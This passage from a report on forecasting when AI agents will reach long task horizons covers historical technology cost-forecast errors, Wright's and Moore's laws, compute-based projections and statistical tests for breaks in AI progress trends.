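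With θ at 0.63, the scaled errors from all the technologies fell close to a single Student's t distribution. The remaining differences were no larger than those chance would produce in simulated data of the same size. For a three-year forecast based on six past changes, the correction raises the typical error from 2.1 to about 2.6 times the volatility.

This is strong evidence that errors grow predictably with time, but weaker evidence about their size. Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 because it made the errors their model predicted match the real ones. When they estimated θ from the individual cost series, the average was only about 0.25, and their test rejected that value. Still, one adjustable number was enough to fit thousands of forecasts at 20 time horizons, which would be surprising if the model were badly wrong.

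They also found that forecasts improved with longer histories, up to 16 yearly changes, the most they tried in the main analysis. If trends had changed often, older data would have made the forecasts worse. Some technologies did change trend abruptly, and the measured errors include the effects of those changes. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, progress showed some sign of being slower than expected, but few series were long enough to test this.

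### From errors in cost to errors in dates

Forecasting the window means predicting when agents will cross a threshold, so the relevant error is the error in the date. If a technology's cost is higher than expected, it reaches its threshold late, by roughly the size of the cost error divided by the yearly drift. When the forecast is based on six past changes and the trend reaches the threshold in three years, the typical error in the date is about 2.1 × K ÷ drift, in years, where K is the volatility. The table applies this formula to five technologies, using Farmer and Lafond's estimates of drift and volatility and leaving out the correction for correlated shocks.

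| Technology | Average yearly fall in cost | Volatility ÷ drift | Typical error in a date three years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 0.5 | 1.0 years |
| Hard disk drives | 44% | 0.6 | 1.2 years |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 36% | 0.8 | 1.8 years |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 1.0 | 2.1 years |
| Solar modules | 10% | 1.5 | 3.2 years |

Forecast dates are imprecise even for fast-improving technologies, because these also tend to be more volatile. Farmer and Lafond found that volatility is about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement in log cost. For a fast technology, the ratio of volatility to improvement in the table is therefore a little over three-quarters on average. A date three years away then has a typical error of about 1.6 years, or two years with correlated shocks.

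The errors are also lopsided. For a technology like transistors, whose volatility is half its drift, a threshold that the trend reaches in three years has about a two-thirds chance of falling between 2.2 and 4.4 years away. The 95% range runs from 1.6 to 6.8 years. The late side is longer because slow progress takes longer to reach the threshold, which gives shocks more time to accumulate. Forecasters who say the window will last "three years, plus or minus one" leave out much of the late side.

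### The solar forecast since 2013

Farmer and Lafond also forecast the future price of solar modules (the panels themselves, without installation). The price was $0.82 per watt in 2013 and had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980. They expected the decline to continue, with about a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

Solar module prices have fallen faster than Farmer and Lafond's middle forecast. In 2019 a module cost $0.38 per watt, according to Our World in Data's *Learning curves*, compared with a middle forecast of $0.45. By the end of 2025 the price was about $0.09, according to PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026* (2026). That is roughly $0.065 in 2013 dollars, compared with a middle forecast of $0.25. The price was near the bottom of the forecast's 95% range for 2025, which ran from about $0.05 to $1.25. Farmer and Lafond's formula gave a price this low about a one-in-twenty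 chance.

The error looks much larger when measured in years. If prices had fallen by a steady 10% a year, modules would not have become this cheap until about 2038, some 13 years later than they did. The forecast range was wide enough to include the actual price, but anyone who had planned around the middle forecast would have been badly surprised.

Some of the fall may not last. Chinese manufacturers had built too many factories, and competition between them drove prices down sharply in 2023 and 2024, before prices rose slightly in 2025. But VDMA's *ITRPV 17 Edition* (2026), the roadmap behind PV Tech's figures, finds that the long-run relationship between price and production has continued despite the increase.

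The result also depends on which price a forecaster uses. PV Tech reports a median of $0.30 per watt in July 2026 for modules assembled in the United States, which is close to the middle of the original forecast once adjusted for inflation. As with chips, one measure of solar progress kept improving while another stalled. The cost of building a solar plant fell by 6% in 2025, according to PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh*. But Dardour and Zamora (2026), writing for the International Renewable Energy Agency, found that the electricity itself cost the same as the year before, because borrowing became more expensive and plants produced slightly less relative to their capacity.

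### Models against experts

An alternative to simple extrapolation is expert judgment, which has a poor record on solar power. pv magazine's *Empirical approach shows PV is getting cheaper than all the forecasters expect* (2023) describes a study of almost 3,000 forecasts for 2010 to 2020. On average, analysts expected prices to fall by 2.6% a year, and even the most ambitious expected only 6%. Experts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond mention that, for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

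In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared experts' cost forecasts for six energy technologies with forecasts they produced from four models, using data available in the same period. They then checked both sets against actual costs in 2019. The models extrapolated cost either against time, as in Moore's law, or against the amount of the technology already deployed.

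The models did better than the experts. Their ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile were much more likely to include the real cost, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from CMCC, an Italian climate research centre that took part in the study. The models' middle forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies. The experts' main fault was overconfidence. Their ranges were again generally narrower than the models' when Meng and colleagues compared forecasts for 2030.

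But the models and the experts both mostly overestimated costs. For five of the six technologies, costs in 2019 were lower than the middle forecasts. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the whole energy sector, as governments introduced policies to support clean technologies. Extrapolation cannot predict such a change if the data contain nothing like it. The six technologies were also exposed to the same policies, so they amount to fewer than six independent tests. None of the forecasts extended more than ten years ahead.

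Experts may be more useful for describing a technology than for predicting its price. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's parts are and how much each installation needs customising. The method then projects costs from the past record of technologies with similar ratings. In a check on three energy technologies, the projected ranges overlapped with 83 to 100% of actual costs. To apply a similar approach to agents, forecasters would ask researchers which parts of their work are hardest to test automatically, rather than when they expect agents to replace them.

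### Do these results apply to AI agents?

The hindcasts cover technologies that succeeded. Our World in Data points out that most technologies, such as bicycles, fridges and coal power plants, do not get exponentially cheaper. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their full records showed no significant improvement. One of these was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster with only the first half of one of those records could not have known to drop that technology. The database also omits inventions that failed before anyone recorded their prices.

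Farmer and Lafond repeated the analysis with random halves of their 53 technologies and got similar results. This shows that no small group of technologies was responsible for the findings, but it doesn't correct for the dataset containing only successes. The hindcasts therefore probably understate how often a promising trend stalls, which makes a long window for agents more likely than the formula implies. The energy forecasts erred in the other direction, so the historical record doesn't support moving every forecast later.

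Another difference is that Farmer and Lafond studied costs, while the window depends on abilities. Cost per watt meant much the same in 2020 as in 1990, but a time horizon depends on which tasks METR chose. Some of the cost data have a similar problem, since products such as televisions improved greatly in quality while their prices changed.

Random variation also works differently. A technology's cost can rise after a bad year, but the horizon of the best model so far cannot fall, so bad luck appears as a delay before the next record. Agents have also improved much faster than any technology in the cost data. DNA sequencing, the fastest of the 53, halved in cost about every ten months, whereas METR's latest doubling time is 3.6 months. Using the cost data to guess the volatility of agents' progress therefore means extrapolating well beyond the range of those data.

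The AI series is also short. METR's horizons go back to 2019, which gives about seven yearly changes, close to the worked case of six. Monthly measurements would improve the estimate of volatility but hardly improve the estimate of drift, which in this model depends only on the first and last points. Starting from 2024 makes the problem worse. With three yearly changes instead of six, the typical error in a three-year forecast rises from 2.1 to 2.4 times the volatility, and the volatility itself is harder to estimate.

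Longer histories produced better forecasts on average in the cost data, which is some reason to keep the early years. But relying on them completely is risky, because growth can slow for a long time. The slower pace Moore announced in 1975 lasted for decades, and the yearly doublings of the 1960s would have been a poor guide to it.

Finally, METR published its first trend in March 2025 and calculated the horizons for 2019 to 2024 retrospectively, when everyone already knew which models were better. A measure that researchers design after the fact can fit the past better than it will fit the future, even if nobody intends this. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts also used past data, but companies and statisticians had mostly recorded those prices for other purposes. Only the results since March 2025 test METR's forecast, and they cover less than two years.

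Most of these differences make agents harder to forecast than transistors or solar panels, so the errors found for other fast-improving technologies are better treated as a minimum. If a forecaster expects the window to close in three years, an error of a year and a half to two years would be ordinary.

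## Should progress be projected against time or against effort?

A Moore's-law forecast simply extends a past trend over time. But technologies improve because people build factories, run experiments and spend money, and people may do more or less of this in future. The alternative is to project progress against a measure of that effort, and to forecast the effort separately.

### Wright's law

The best-known forecast of this kind dates from 1936, when Theodore Wright proposed it for aircraft. Wright's law, or the experience curve, relates a product's cost to its cumulative production, the total number of units ever made:

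cost = cost of the first unit × (cumulative production)^(−w)

Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). The saving per doubling, 1 − 2^(−w), is the learning rate. If the learning rate is 20%, then 2^(−w) is 0.8 and w is 0.32. A product that costs $100 today will cost $80 after one more doubling, $64 after two and $33 after five.

Wright's law and Moore's law look like rival theories, but they usually make the same forecast. Sahal, whose argument Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, revived, showed why. Suppose cumulative production grows at a steady rate g, so that after t years it has multiplied by e^(g × t). Putting this into Wright's formula gives

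cost after t years = cost today × e^(−w × g × t)

If cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g, Wright's law implies the same steady decline in cost as Moore's law, at a rate of w × g, where w is the Wright's law exponent. For example, if production doubles every two years, g is 0.35, and with a 20% learning rate (a 20% fall in cost per doubling) the cost falls by about 11% a year. In that case, price data alone can't distinguish the two laws.

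The two forecasts diverge when g changes. Suppose production doubles every two years for a decade, which brings the $100 product down to $33, and then doubles only every four years. Moore's law still predicts that the cost will reach $21 in year 14, but Wright's law predicts year 18. If annual production instead stopped growing after that decade, the next doubling of the cumulative total would take about three years, and each later doubling would take twice as long as the one before.

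### Hindcasts on 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues tested both laws on 62 technologies with records of 10 to 39 years. They also tested a version of Wright's law with a one-year lag, two formulas that combined simpler ones, and Goddard's formula, which is based on annual production and captures economies of scale. They ran hindcasts from every possible starting year, as Farmer and Lafond later did, but fitted each formula to all the data before that year.

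Wright's law made the best forecasts and Moore's law came close behind, with most of the difference between them at long range. Goddard's formula was worse at short range, which suggests that cumulative production contains some information that annual production does not. The formula that combined Wright's and Moore's laws fitted the past well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

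The narrow advantage of Wright's law would be less useful in practice, because the test used actual production figures, which a forecaster in the starting year would have had to predict. The technology also mattered far more than the formula, since errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

For all the formulas, the square root of the error in log cost grew by about 0.025 for each year further ahead the forecast was, so the error itself grew faster at longer ranges. Using data through 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that household solar power would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error of a factor of two, and 2 cents in 2030, with a typical error of a factor of about five.

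In nearly every case, cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially, and the measured w was close to the value Sahal's argument predicts. This explains the near-tie, but it also means the data contain few of the slowdowns that would show which law is right.

### Does production cause the fall in cost?

The usual explanation of Wright's law is learning by doing, in which workers and engineers find savings as they make more units. But causation can also run the other way, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Suppose the cost of a product falls by 10% a year thanks to research done elsewhere, and sales grow by 20% a year in response. A forecaster who plotted cost against production would find a learning rate of about 33%, although nobody had learned anything from production. A government that subsidised extra production based on that figure would not make the cost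 fall any faster.

To separate the two, researchers need cases where production changed for reasons unrelated to cost. Nagy and colleagues had few such cases because annual production rarely fell much in their data.

The same problem arises with AI agents, where the nearest equivalent of production is the computing power and research labour used to improve models. More computing power may produce better agents, but these also attract the customers and investors who pay for it. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. It could hardly have raised that money with its 2023 models.

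### A forecast based on computing power

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, project time horizons against computing power instead of time. They distinguish between training compute, which goes into the run that produces a model, and experimental compute, which goes into finding better algorithms. A better algorithm acts like extra training compute, so doubling its efficiency has the same effect as doubling the computation in the training run. With growth rates measured in logarithms, the two contributions add up:

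horizon growth = s × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

s measures how strongly the horizon responds to training compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at 0.45, which means ten times as much training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

Algorithmic progress in turn depends on experiments, and it gets harder as researchers use up the easy ideas:

growth of algorithmic efficiency is proportional to (experimental compute)^λ ÷ (algorithmic efficiency)^β

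When experimental compute grows steadily, this rate settles at the level where the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. At that level, efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, it follows that

horizon growth = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth of computing power

By one estimate, λ/β is about 0.95 for OpenAI, so the multiplier is about 0.9. That agrees with OpenAI's record from 2018 to 2025, when its computing power and its models' horizons grew at nearly the same rate. Whatever the multiplier, halving the growth of computing power halves the growth of horizons. A doubling time of seven months becomes 14 months, so going from a one-hour horizon to a work-year takes almost 13 years instead of six and a half.

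Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections, which The Information reported in September 2025, to estimate the effect of slower growth in computing power. The projections imply that OpenAI's computing power will keep growing at about its past rate until 2028 and then slow. Agents would then reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend implies.

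The delay is longer at 80% because agents reach that milestone later, so more of the progress towards it falls in the slow period. Suppose horizons double every seven months for three years and every 14 months after that. A milestone six doublings away then arrives six months late, while one ten doublings away arrives almost three years late.

The seven-year delay assumes that agents are still far from the milestone in 2028, which now looks doubtful. At the current pace, their 50% reliability horizon will reach a work-month in mid-2027. Their 80% horizon would reach that length in the second half of 2028 if it stays about a twelfth as long as the 50% horizon, as it was for Claude Opus 4.6. The slowdown would then barely affect either milestone, though it could still delay horizons of a work-year or longer.

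### How good is the evidence for the model?

Whitfill and colleagues tested the link between training compute and horizons in two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but share nearly the same algorithms. Their horizons, most of them inferred from benchmark scores, rose with training compute in a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales, with similar slopes across families and benchmarks. Because the algorithms hardly varied, this is fairly good evidence that training compute itself lengthens horizons.

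The line flattened somewhat for the largest models. If that flattening is real, a slowdown would delay a one-week horizon at 50% reliability by seven years instead of two. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider evidence from two model families decisive.

The comparison also doesn't test the link from experimental compute to better algorithms. Under the model's assumption that computing power is the only bottleneck, extra labour from people or AI makes no difference, so software cannot speed up its own improvement. If experimental compute stopped growing, algorithmic progress would slow towards zero, however good AI became at research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that there is a good chance this assumption is wrong.

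When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, halving the growth of computing power cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But OpenAI's staff had been growing only 1.6-fold a year. If agents count as researchers, the supply of labour can grow much faster, and a shortage of chips may matter less.

Horizons have also grown faster since the paper than the model can easily explain. They now grow about tenfold a year, and if the 2018–2025 ratio of horizon growth to computing power growth had held, computing power would have grown tenfold a year too. Epoch AI finds that spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Chips are also getting cheaper for the same performance, but not nearly fast enough to close the gap. Companies could have moved chips from serving customers to research, but they can't keep doing that indefinitely.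 Some of the speed-up therefore probably came from something other than computing power.

### Computing power or algorithms?

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities over the past few years, according to a Chinese report on the post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The post includes the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

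GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train by Epoch AI's estimate, so these Claude models used less than five times as much. That is far below the earlier trend. Training compute for leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year, and three years of that growth would have multiplied it by about 90. However, the claim covers only "most" models, and Vladimir Nesov points out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more.

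Estimates for the whole industry split progress more evenly between algorithms and training compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so developers can reach the same ability a year later with a sixth of the training compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate a 3.5-fold yearly improvement from METR's time horizons, with a range from about twofold to 37-fold. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, algorithms account for 54% of the growth in effective compute on the first estimate and 45% on the second.

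Tests on small models suggest slower progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models using combinations of public datasets and public training recipes from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 1.9-fold a year.

The small scale may explain much of the difference. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson discusses algorithms whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. In his invented example, a method saves 10% on a small run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. The larger gain counts as algorithmic progress, but it requires the larger run. Davidson thinks this effect is small under the measure of progress that companies probably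 use. Where it is large, slower growth in computing power would also slow measured algorithmic progress.

Reinforcement learning is just as hard to classify. 机器之心 reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had practically the same pretraining loss, while their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI rose from 130 to 140.5. Companies had found better ways to train models after pretraining, but those methods also use a lot of computing power.

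Even if algorithms account for most of the gains, progress could still depend on computing power. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, computing power used for experiments produces better algorithms, so a company could train every model with the same number of operations and still need more and more chips to improve its algorithms. This is compatible with Kaplan's view that computing power is perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

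Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes a similar point about METR's estimate that AI caused 80% of the speed-up in Anthropic's research. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more chips for their experiments. Allowing for those extra chips brings AI's share below half. The calculation uses a formula in which doubling research labour speeds up software progress by 46% and doubling research compute speeds it up by 37%. If the formula is about right, a shortage of chips would slow progress but not stop it.

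### The falling cost of using AI

The price of using AI has also fallen much faster than the price of chips. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

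This trend against time is not perfectly steady. The price of a newly reached score falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up, so part of the early fall may reflect shrinking profit margins rather than better technology.

As agents need less computing power to run, a company with a fixed number of chips can run several times as many agents of a given ability each year, though this doesn't directly lengthen the longest task an agent can do. Even if chip supplies stalled, agents could therefore keep spreading into more jobs, and laboratories could keep assigning more of them to research.

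### Will computing power keep growing until 2030?

Epoch AI's projections of training compute differ. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, from 2024, estimated that chip supplies could support a training run of 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 operations by 2030. Training compute would have to grow 5.6-fold a year from 10^26 operations in 2026 to reach even the bottom of that range. A year later, *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicted that growth would soon slow. Larger data centres take longer to build, and the sums are so large that investors will want to see returns from one round before they pay for the next.

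The slowdown had not reached the leading companies' spending by November 2026, but growth across the industry is slower than at Anthropic or OpenAI. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. The leading companies can outgrow the industry only by taking a larger share of its chips, which they can't do indefinitely.

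Money is another limit. Anthropic is spending close to $40 billion a year on computing. Four more years of fourfold annual growth would bring that to about $10 trillion a year, roughly a third of current US economic output. Unless AI makes the economy much larger by then, spending growth has to slow before 2030.

How much this lengthens the window depends on how closely horizons follow computing power. The table shows how long horizons take to grow from one working week to one work-year, an increase of 5.6 doublings. The middle column assumes horizons and computing power grow at the same rate, as they did at OpenAI until 2025. The right-hand column assumes fourfold growth in computing power produces the current doubling time of 3.6 months.

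| Yearly growth of computing power | Time to a work-year horizon, 2018–2025 ratio | Time to a work-year horizon, recent ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 34 months | 20 months |
| 2.5-fold | 51 months | 31 months |
| 1.5-fold | 116 months | 70 months |

The right-hand column fits recent progress better, but it is based on the assumption that computing power caused the whole speed-up. If research done by AI caused part of it, slower growth in computing power would delay agents by less than the lower rows suggest. At the current pace, agents would reach a work-year horizon in the second half of 2028, so a forecaster who ends the window there can mostly rely on the trend over time. A forecaster who ends it at 100 work-years, nearly seven doublings later, also needs to estimate how fast computing power will grow after 2028.

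## Can a statistical test show that the trend has changed speed?

Forecasts of the window usually assume a single doubling time, but METR's estimates of that doubling time depend heavily on the year the data starts. One explanation is that progress sped up at some date, a change statisticians call a structural break. If so, forecasters should rely mainly on data from after the break. Otherwise, dropping the earlier years makes the forecast worse, since longer histories generally predict better, as Farmer and Lafond found.

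A test for a change in speed has to show that two lines fit the data better than one by more than chance would produce. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, even when the data contain no break, because they have more freedom to follow random variation. Looking at a chart therefore doesn't settle the matter.

### A break at a known date

The economist Gregory Chow proposed the standard test in 1960, for researchers who already have a date in mind. They fit one line to all the data, then separate lines to the data before and after that date. For each fit they add up the squared distances between the points and the line, which gives the sum of squared residuals, or SSR. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the test statistic, which in words is

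F = [(SSR of one line − SSR of two lines) ÷ k] ÷ [SSR of two lines ÷ (n − 2k)]

Here n is the number of data points and k is the number of coefficients in each line, which is 2 (a starting level and a slope). The top of the fraction is the improvement in fit for each extra coefficient, and the bottom is the scatter that remains. If the trend has no break, F is usually around 1, and with 17 data points it exceeds 3.8, the 5% critical value, only 5% of the time.

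The test is valid only if the researcher chose the date for reasons unrelated to the data. Economists blame the 1974 oil shock for slower growth because they saw growth slow after it, so a Chow test at 1974 proves little. Similarly, someone who tests for a break in 2024 after noticing that time horizons bend upwards there has picked the date most likely to show one.

### Searching for the date

When the date is unknown, researchers can calculate F at every candidate date and keep the largest value, called the supremum or sup-F. The search leaves out dates near either end, where one of the two lines would have too few points (Hansen 2012, *Structural Breaks*).

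The largest of many F values tends to be high even when nothing has changed, so searching for the date of a change requires a higher critical value. In large samples, the 5% critical value for a change in two coefficients is 3.0 if the date is known in advance and about 5.9 after searching the middle 70% of the dates. These figures don't quite apply to a line plotted against time, so researchers often simulate the critical value.

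Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, did this for a benchmark of how well models design machine-learning experiments and interpret the results. Their main measure, the compute multiplier, is the computing time the best human expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needed. For 17 leading models, a single line explained 82% of the variation in the logarithm of this multiplier, and two lines explained 96%. The formula then gives

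F = [(0.96 − 0.82) ÷ 2] ÷ [0.04 ÷ 13] ≈ 23

or 26.5 before rounding. The largest F was at the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Jaffe and Sherburn then generated 3,000 artificial series with no break and repeated the whole search on each. Fewer than one in a thousand had an F as high as the real data. The multiplier had doubled every 14 months before the break and every three months after it.

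They ran the same search on the models' final scores, ignoring how much computing time the models had used. The largest F was 7.2, again at GPT-5.2. If they had chosen that date in advance, an F this high would have had less than a 1% chance of arising by luck. After accounting for having searched many dates, they put the chance at 12%, so they kept a single trend line.

Even when it is clear that the trend broke, the date of the break is uncertain. When Jaffe and Sherburn resampled their tasks and runs, the break fell at GPT-5.2 in only 48% of the samples and at GPT-5.4, the next most common, in 20%. Allowing for uncertainty about the date widened the range for the new doubling time from 2.3–4.8 months to 1.7–5.0 months.

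Searching for the date also makes real breaks harder to detect. According to the documentation for Stata, a statistical software package, supremum tests have much less power than tests that combine the F values from all the dates. An average of the F values works best when the change is small. Leaving out the ends of the data is a bigger problem for forecasters, who most want to know about the last few months. *Testing for Structural Stability in the Whole Sample* points out that most research assumes the break lies in the middle of the data.

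### Several breaks

A trend can change speed more than once. Aptech's *Structural Breaks* describes a general model in which m breaks divide the data into m + 1 periods, and some coefficients can change between periods while others stay the same. The economists Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed the usual way to estimate such a model. Their method finds the break dates that minimize the total sum of squared residuals (SSR) for a given number of breaks.

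With 17 models there are only 120 ways to place two breaks, so a computer can try them all. Long economic series have too many combinations for that, so Bai and Perron's procedure calculates the SSR of each possible stretch of data once, then builds the best division of the whole series from the best divisions of its shorter parts.

The researcher must still choose the number of breaks. One way is to assume there are none and run a supremum test. If it finds a break, the researcher tests the data on each side for another, and continues until no test finds one. Each round needs a higher critical value because it searches more stretches of data.

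Another way is to use an information criterion, which penalises every extra parameter. The most common one for this purpose is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = n × ln(SSR ÷ n) + p × ln(n)

Here p is the number of parameters, including the break dates, and the model with the lowest BIC is preferred. With 17 points, ln(n) is 2.8, so each added parameter has to reduce the first term by more than 2.8 to lower the BIC. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds a penalty of only 2 per parameter, so it allows more breaks.

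Neither method works well on a short series. If AI progress had sped up in both April 2024 and December 2025, the last of the three periods would contain only the record-setting models of the past year.

### How long would a speed-up take to show?

Suppose the doubling time of the time horizon suddenly falls from 7 months to 3.6. Suppose also that a new record model appears every two months, and that the horizons scatter around their trend with a standard deviation of half a doubling.

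Two months add 0.29 doublings at the old pace and 0.56 at the new one. The first record after the change therefore lies 0.27 doublings above the old trend on average, about half the normal scatter. The second lies 0.54 above it, the third 0.81 and the fourth 1.08.

Later models carry more information because the gap is wider, so the best test gives them more weight. If the forecaster knows the old trend exactly and the scatter of each model is independent, the expected signal after n releases, in standard errors, is

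signal = (0.27 ÷ 0.5) × √(1² + 2² + … + n²)

A one-sided test at the 5% level requires a result of at least 1.64 standard errors. To pass it 80% of the time, the expected signal must be 0.84 standard errors higher, or about 2.5. The expected signal is 2.0 after three releases and 3.0 after four, so the forecaster has to wait for four releases, or eight months.

Real forecasters have to estimate the old trend. With 12 earlier records covering two years, they need about six new releases for the test, even if they know the date of the change. If they have to search for the date, they need still more. The usual large-sample critical value for one changing coefficient is then 8.7, which corresponds to 2.9 standard errors instead of 1.64. A simple bend in a line needs a somewhat lower value, so the last row of the table is an upper estimate.

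| What the forecaster knows | Releases needed | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| The old trend and the date of the change | 4 | 8 months |
| The date of the change, and 12 earlier records | 6 | 12 months |
| Only the 12 earlier records | up to 10 | up to 20 months |

These delays are long compared with the window. At the faster pace, agents go from a one-hour horizon to a work-month in about 27 months, so even the shortest delay would take up 30% of that window. Going from a work-week horizon to a work-year takes 20 months. If the speed-up began when agents were at the work-week horizon, a forecaster who had to search for its date might confirm it only as the window closed. Until then, a forecast based on the old trend would allow 39 months for the same progress.

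The example also optimistically assumes that how far one model lands above or below the trend doesn't help predict where the next one will land. In Farmer and Lafond's random walk, each shock is permanent. If every new record added a permanent shock of half a doubling, the test would need 22 releases, or 44 months, even if the forecaster knew the old trend exactly.

But it makes sense for forecasters to shift their forecasts gradually over those months rather than wait for a significant result. Suppose someone who knows the old trend starts out thinking that a speed-up to 3.6 months is as likely as no change. If the speed-up is real and the scatter is independent, the typical odds in its favour are about 2 to 1 after two releases, 8 to 1 after three and nearly 80 to 1 after four.

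Ho and colleagues report much faster detection. They simulated benchmark scores for a world in which AI progress suddenly doubles in speed, almost the same change as in the example. Their method detected the change within two to three months when noise was moderate. But it counted any sufficiently large increase in the fitted slope as a detection, without a significance test. When they simulated steady progress, the method falsely reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation, and that false-alarm rate is too high for it to confirm one.

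Very large accelerations are easier to detect. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) discusses a threshold at which a model makes AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. If horizons normally doubled every 3.6 months, three months at five times the pace would produce 4.2 doublings instead of 0.8. The difference is more than six times the scatter in the example, so a single release would be enough to detect it.

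This kind of threshold needs a fixed baseline period. If a company kept updating the trend with its latest models, gradual acceleration would raise the baseline too, and progress might never exceed it by the required amount. The same problem affects a forecaster who refits the trend after every release and checks only whether the newest model is on the line.

### The acceleration of 2024

In December 2025, Epoch AI looked for a break in the trend of its capabilities index, the ECI. It extended the index back to December 2021 and kept the 17 models that had set a record when they came out. It then fitted two lines that met at the break, trying 5,000 possible dates for it.

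The best-fitting date for a change in speed was 8 April 2024. The leading models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 8 points a year before that date and about 15 points a year after it. A similar analysis of METR's time horizons found a 40% speed-up in October 2024, which would shorten a doubling time from seven months to five.

The bent line has two more parameters than the straight one, the change in slope and the date of that change. They add 5.7 to the BIC, about 2.8 each, but the better fit lowers it by about 9, so the BIC falls from 50.4 to 47.0. If both models were equally likely beforehand, this makes a break about 5.7 times as likely as a constant pace.

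That is moderate evidence. A search over thousands of dates arguably gives a model more freedom than one ordinary parameter does, and counting the date as two parameters would shrink its BIC advantage from 3.4 to 0.6. Epoch AI also resampled the data 2,000 times, and the model with the break had the lower BIC in about 80% of the samples.

The size and date of the change are also uncertain. The 90% range is 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier pace for the speed-up, and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. The estimate of the earlier pace relies partly on models from before 2023, which have few benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues also found a break in April 2024, with a speed-up of 1.95 times, but they used closely related data, and their method is the one that often gives false alarms.

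A bent line can also fit better than a straight one when progress has been accelerating smoothly, a possibility that Epoch AI had not tested. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight curves on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

The candidate curves included a single straight line, a line with at most one break, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. Reasoning models produce a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. The other five curves became steeper over time in different ways, including a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

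More flexible curves fit the past better, so Epoch AI judged the curves with hindcasts. It used expanding-window validation, fitting each curve to the early models and then refitting it as later models were added one at a time. Epoch AI decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their error over the following six months, so it couldn't pick the forecast length that gave the most striking result.

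Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. On those three, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions overall. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep.

This combination explains why separate lines worked so well. A smooth curve or two lines that have to meet can become steeper but can't jump. Sorting models by type instead of date also helps when companies release reasoning and non-reasoning models in the same months. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model from February 2025, had an ECI of about 137, hardly higher than the 136 its small reasoning model o1-mini had reached five months earlier. With a single line, this would have to count as a period of almost no progress.

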